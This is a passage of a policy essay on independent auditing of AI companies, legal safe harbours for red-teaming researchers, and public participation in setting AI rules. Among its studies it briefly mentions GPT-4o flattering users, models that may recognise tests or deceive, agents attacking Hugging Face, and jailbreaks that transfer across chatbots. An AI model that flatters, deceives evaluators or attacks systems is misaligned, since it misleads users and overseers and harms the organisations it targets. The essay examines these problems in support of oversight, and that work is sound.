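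Another gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it does bar the company under evaluation from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI itself reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, an offer that Goodfire turned down. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

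Bak-Coleman also complains that the checklist wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator's sister owned shares in the company, and that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A longer checklist would cover relatives' shares. Donors' stakes are harder to deal with, because so many AI safety donors made their money in technology. His most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to influence current reports. METR's footnote supports this objection, and no disclosure form can solve the problem as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

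### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to have a yearly independent audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system involving 473 plants.

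The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others as they were. In the treatment group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated a random fifth of the pollution readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, evidently because honest reports made them expect trouble from the regulator. The worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

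Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but the purpose of each is clear. Central payment means the auditor doesn't depend on the plant for income. Random assignment means the plant can't replace the auditor the next year because of a harsh report. The second measurement catches careless or corrupt auditors.

AI companies have copied part of the first feature. METR's donors pay its staff, although the companies supply free model access. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic resembles the old system in Gujarat. Nobody assigns AI evaluators at random. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own, which experts told Reuters was a concern. A central body could instead approve, say, five qualified teams and draw one by lot for each assessment. A team that published an embarrassing report would still have a one-in-five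 chance of getting the next job.

Repeat checks hardly exist either. A second team with the same access could redo a random fifth of METR's analyses at Anthropic, including the parts that readers can't see. This would take time and expose more people to the company's secrets, but it would help with a problem McCandlish has admitted, that redactions make METR's work harder to check. Accuracy bonuses would be much more difficult, because a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe may never have a correct answer to compare it with, whereas a smoke reading can be compared with another taken the same week.

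Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters. If a randomly assigned evaluator reported a serious danger at Anthropic or OpenAI, the company would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but no regulator would be there to act on the report. The experiment is good evidence that changing who hires and pays auditors makes their reports more truthful, but weaker evidence that companies would respond the same way without a regulator.

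### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, and even testing a model through an ordinary account can be risky. To measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, a researcher has to ask for such advice hundreds of times, which can easily break the company's terms of service. The company may close the account, and in the worst case the researcher may be sued under anti-hacking laws.

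Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that they discouraged useful research. Companies often promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, but these promises generally did not cover research into a model's harmful answers. Some companies ran programmes for researchers, which let them influence who could study their models. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the paper's proposals.

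The first proposal is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts from suspension. Companies can reasonably object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that the company doesn't have to trust everyone and can't pick its own critics. A company could also keep its automatic suspensions but give researchers a fair and quick way to appeal.

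In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also may not cover studies of bias or bad medical advice, which might not count as security research.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so if a researcher tells only OpenAI, users of Claude and Gemini may remain exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes who could be harmed. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports, with legal protection for the people who send them, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern.

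A safe harbour protects the accounts of researchers who use public models, so they don't have to worry about whether the company will invite them back. But it wouldn't have let anyone see the messages behind the Hugging Face attack or learn the speed of Anthropic's unreleased models.

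## What the public can contribute

An evaluator with full access to a model can estimate how likely it is to cause an accident, but not how much danger other people should have to accept. For example, a new model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. Six months of extra work would remove the danger, but ten patients would die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to discover. With these invented figures, the expected number of deaths is ten either way. Someone has to decide whether a small chance of disaster is worse than ten almost certain deaths, and whether patients or bystanders should carry the risk. AI researchers have no more authority on those questions than other members of the public.

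Members of the public can also report harms they encounter while using AI products, as ChatGPT's users did when GPT-4o began to flatter them. But a company that listens only to its users won't hear from everyone its systems affect. A person whose job application an AI system rejects, for example, may never have used a chatbot. People with no stake in a company can also ask for measures it would rather leave out of its safety proposals, such as liability for accidents.

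A poll can't show whether a model can recognise a test or whether a safeguard would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A model may be deceptive even if 80% of people believe it is honest. Many decisions, however, require both technical findings and value judgments. Whether to release a model depends on its test results and on how much risk is tolerable. Specialists should judge the results, but they shouldn't decide alone how much risk to accept.

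### What surveys find

Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts found through AI conferences. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of the public, 51% were more concerned, compared with 15% of the experts, and 11% were more excited, compared with 47% of the experts.

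Pew asked the public and experts whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% of the public and 56% of the experts chose "not far enough". This doesn't show support for any particular law, because someone who wants stronger privacy rules and someone who wants to ban superintelligence would both give that answer.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. On the question about excitement and concern, worried members of the public outnumbered enthusiastic ones by 40 percentage points. When Pew asked the same people whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally, 43% expected harm and 24% expected benefit, a gap of 19 points. A campaigner could accurately quote the first result, and a company the second. The two questions measure different things, since a person can fear for the country and still expect to do well.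 Pew did its surveys in 2024, before the accidents and resignations of 2026.

### A constitution with public input

In 2023 Anthropic asked members of the public to write principles for an AI model, rather than choose among prewritten answers as they would in a survey. The company trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list. With the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, the company asked about 1,000 Americans to write another.

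For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who already knew something about generative AI, because pilot participants without that knowledge had often submitted confused statements. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution.

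The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected statement said that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. The organisers excluded it because they wanted principles for a chatbot's behaviour. The proposal may be a bad idea, but the public has a right to an opinion on who may use AI.

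To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used people's votes to sort them into two opinion groups, A and B. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 95% of group A and 40% of group B supported would score 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). It would fail even if group A were twice as large as group B, in which case 77% of all participants would have agreed with it.

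*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because either group could block a statement that the other liked. But the formula doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups, as wheelchair users might be.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the public's model explained why scientists think it was real. The public's choices evidently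 didn't ruin the product, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

Anthropic could still decide what to do with the result. In March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Most of the other principles were the ones it had published in May 2023, according to *The Claude 3 Model Family*.

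In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a long document explaining the reasons behind Claude's values. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it didn't mention a new public process. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep control of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that the constitutional approach had helped the company present Claude as the safer choice for businesses. There were also practical difficulties, because the researchers had found the training harder than they expected, and statements collected for a list of rules don't fit easily into a long explanation of values.

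### OpenAI's grants for democratic input

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. Each team had to test its method on at least 500 people. OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as when an AI assistant should offer emotional support or give medical advice. Teams could add their own, but the grants covered only the behaviour of models. The company said the results were not meant to be binding, at least for now, and that it cared more about finding better methods than about the answers.

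Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants for democratic input to AI. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the winning teams found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that opposing groups could both accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

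OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to turn public input into changes to its models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the team asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that people liked the rules, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

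Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The public therefore had some influence on the rules, which is more than the original grants promised. But OpenAI chose the prompts, prepared the answers and made the final decisions, and it didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI has since said it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

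Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the public how a chatbot should answer. In these exercises, neither asked whether it should build a more powerful one, how fast, or who should pay for an accident. Incentives could explain this, since delaying a chatbot costs a company far more than making it more tactful. OpenAI said it focused on a model's behaviour because it can change that behaviour and test the result. It also acknowledged that democratic methods could apply to wider questions, such as how to share AI's benefits.

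### Whom developers consult in practice

Most AI developers never run exercises like these. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on consulting people with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the United Nations and campaign groups, but no companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended consultation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions.

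The researchers then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for consulting people was to understand their needs (58%), and 48% of respondents wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give power to the people the system affected.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affected the group | Respondents who involved the group |
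|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58% involved typical users. Kallina and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives. Users can help a company make something customers will buy, and lawyers can help it avoid lawsuits. If a hospital buys software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, the developer has a clear reason to interview the doctors. It has less reason to interview the patients, who aren't paying for the software and might say they don't want it.

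The timing of consultation also fits this explanation. Developers mostly brought in outsiders to try a prototype, by which point it was too late to change what the system was for. Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from consultation could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One described management's attitude to a risk for vulnerable people: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

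Developers faced obstacles besides money. Seven interviewees said that consultation could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed, and some of them attributed this to egos and careers. The study may not describe Anthropic or OpenAI, because its sample covered many industries and the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a paid survey website. Kallina and colleagues found no sign that developers consulted the public more when their system affected the public, but only about five respondents had consulted the public at all, too few to detect a difference.

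### The objection that people don't know enough

A company could reply that most people know too little about AI to give useful advice, or that whoever talks to them last will sway them. The opinions that changed overnight in OpenAI's grant projects seem to support this, as does Anthropic's decision to screen out people who had not heard of generative AI.

People can learn, though, when they have time and a reason to. The best evidence comes from subjects other than AI. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major political issues. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. Participants moved closer to their political opponents in their policy opinions and in how they felt about each other, which is the opposite of what we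 should expect if they were only becoming more loyal to their own side's slogans.

The experiment can't show that the new opinions were wiser. The organisers also choose the briefing papers and the experts, so a company that ran its own event could steer participants without lying. An independent organiser and speakers from opposing sides would reduce this danger. OpenAI's 2025 study involved much less deliberation, because participants ranked the answers to each prompt and didn't have to weigh principles against each other.

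A lack of technical knowledge also matters less for some questions than for others. A person needs hours of explanation to judge a test of a model's honesty, but very little to say whether a company should be liable if its AI agents break into a hospital's computers.

### AI representatives

Long discussions are expensive, and few people have time for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. All of the researchers have ties to Google DeepMind, which could benefit from a cheap way to consult the public.

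In their main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities for an AI safety topic. For privacy, for example, one of the priorities was limits on government surveillance. Each person tried three methods, on different topics:

- They joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people.
- An AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents.
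- A single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

On a ten-point scale, participants rated the direct discussion 7.6, the representatives 6.9 and the single model 6.1. By this measure, representatives recovered just over half of the satisfaction lost when a single model replaced direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 68%, which fits a separate satisfaction questionnaire. They didn't test a discussion among real people, but when they asked participants to compare the representatives with one, opinion split evenly.

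Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but an agent can state someone's opinion correctly and still serve them badly. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four other companies' models. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct their agent could therefore get more than their share. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

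An agent may also keep arguing for an opinion that the person it represents has given up. Participants represented by an agent changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the start and the end, but the agent interviewed them only at the start, so anyone persuaded partway through could not tell it.

Replacing people entirely with simulated ones would be worse, because a company could then announce a consensus that no actual person shared. In an earlier test, the researchers had agents represent simulated people and write rules for groups of AI agents. The simulated people were so easy to please that every discussion ended at the first opportunity.

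Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents representing the public could discuss confidential information that a company can't show people directly. That would allow consultation on unreleased models, but people couldn't check how their agent had used information they weren't allowed to see. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

### Consultation that changes nothing

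Even a well-designed consultation can do harm if the company has already made its decision and the consultation only makes it look democratic. Critics call this participation washing, and OpenAI listed it among the risks when it launched its grants. The risk is greatest when a company chooses the question, the participants and the recommendations it will follow. It can then consult people on a minor question, such as how polite a chatbot should be, and still advertise that the public helps govern its AI.

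A citizens' assembly can have more power. In an assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations, usually to a government. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly couldn't make law, but parliament had set it up and the government had to respond to each recommendation, so politicians couldn't quietly ignore it. A parliamentary committee studied the report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

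Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, with 60 randomly chosen members. Negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence those terms. Its recommendations could still inform later policy, but the timing shows how easily a government can consult people sincerely and leave them little to decide.

Public consultation can be worthwhile without being binding. If it were binding, the public might require something unsafe or impossible, and the company would still be responsible for the result. Anthropic added only one principle, but reported that it reduced stereotyping in Claude's answers. OpenAI published the proposals it adopted and those it turned down, which lets outsiders see where it disagreed with the public.

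A company that wanted to show it was listening could say in advance which decision was open and promise to explain any recommendation it rejected. For example, it could ask a citizens' assembly how large a risk of a serious accident would justify delaying its next model. If it then delayed a profitable model because of the answer, outsiders would have good evidence that the public had changed the company's decision.
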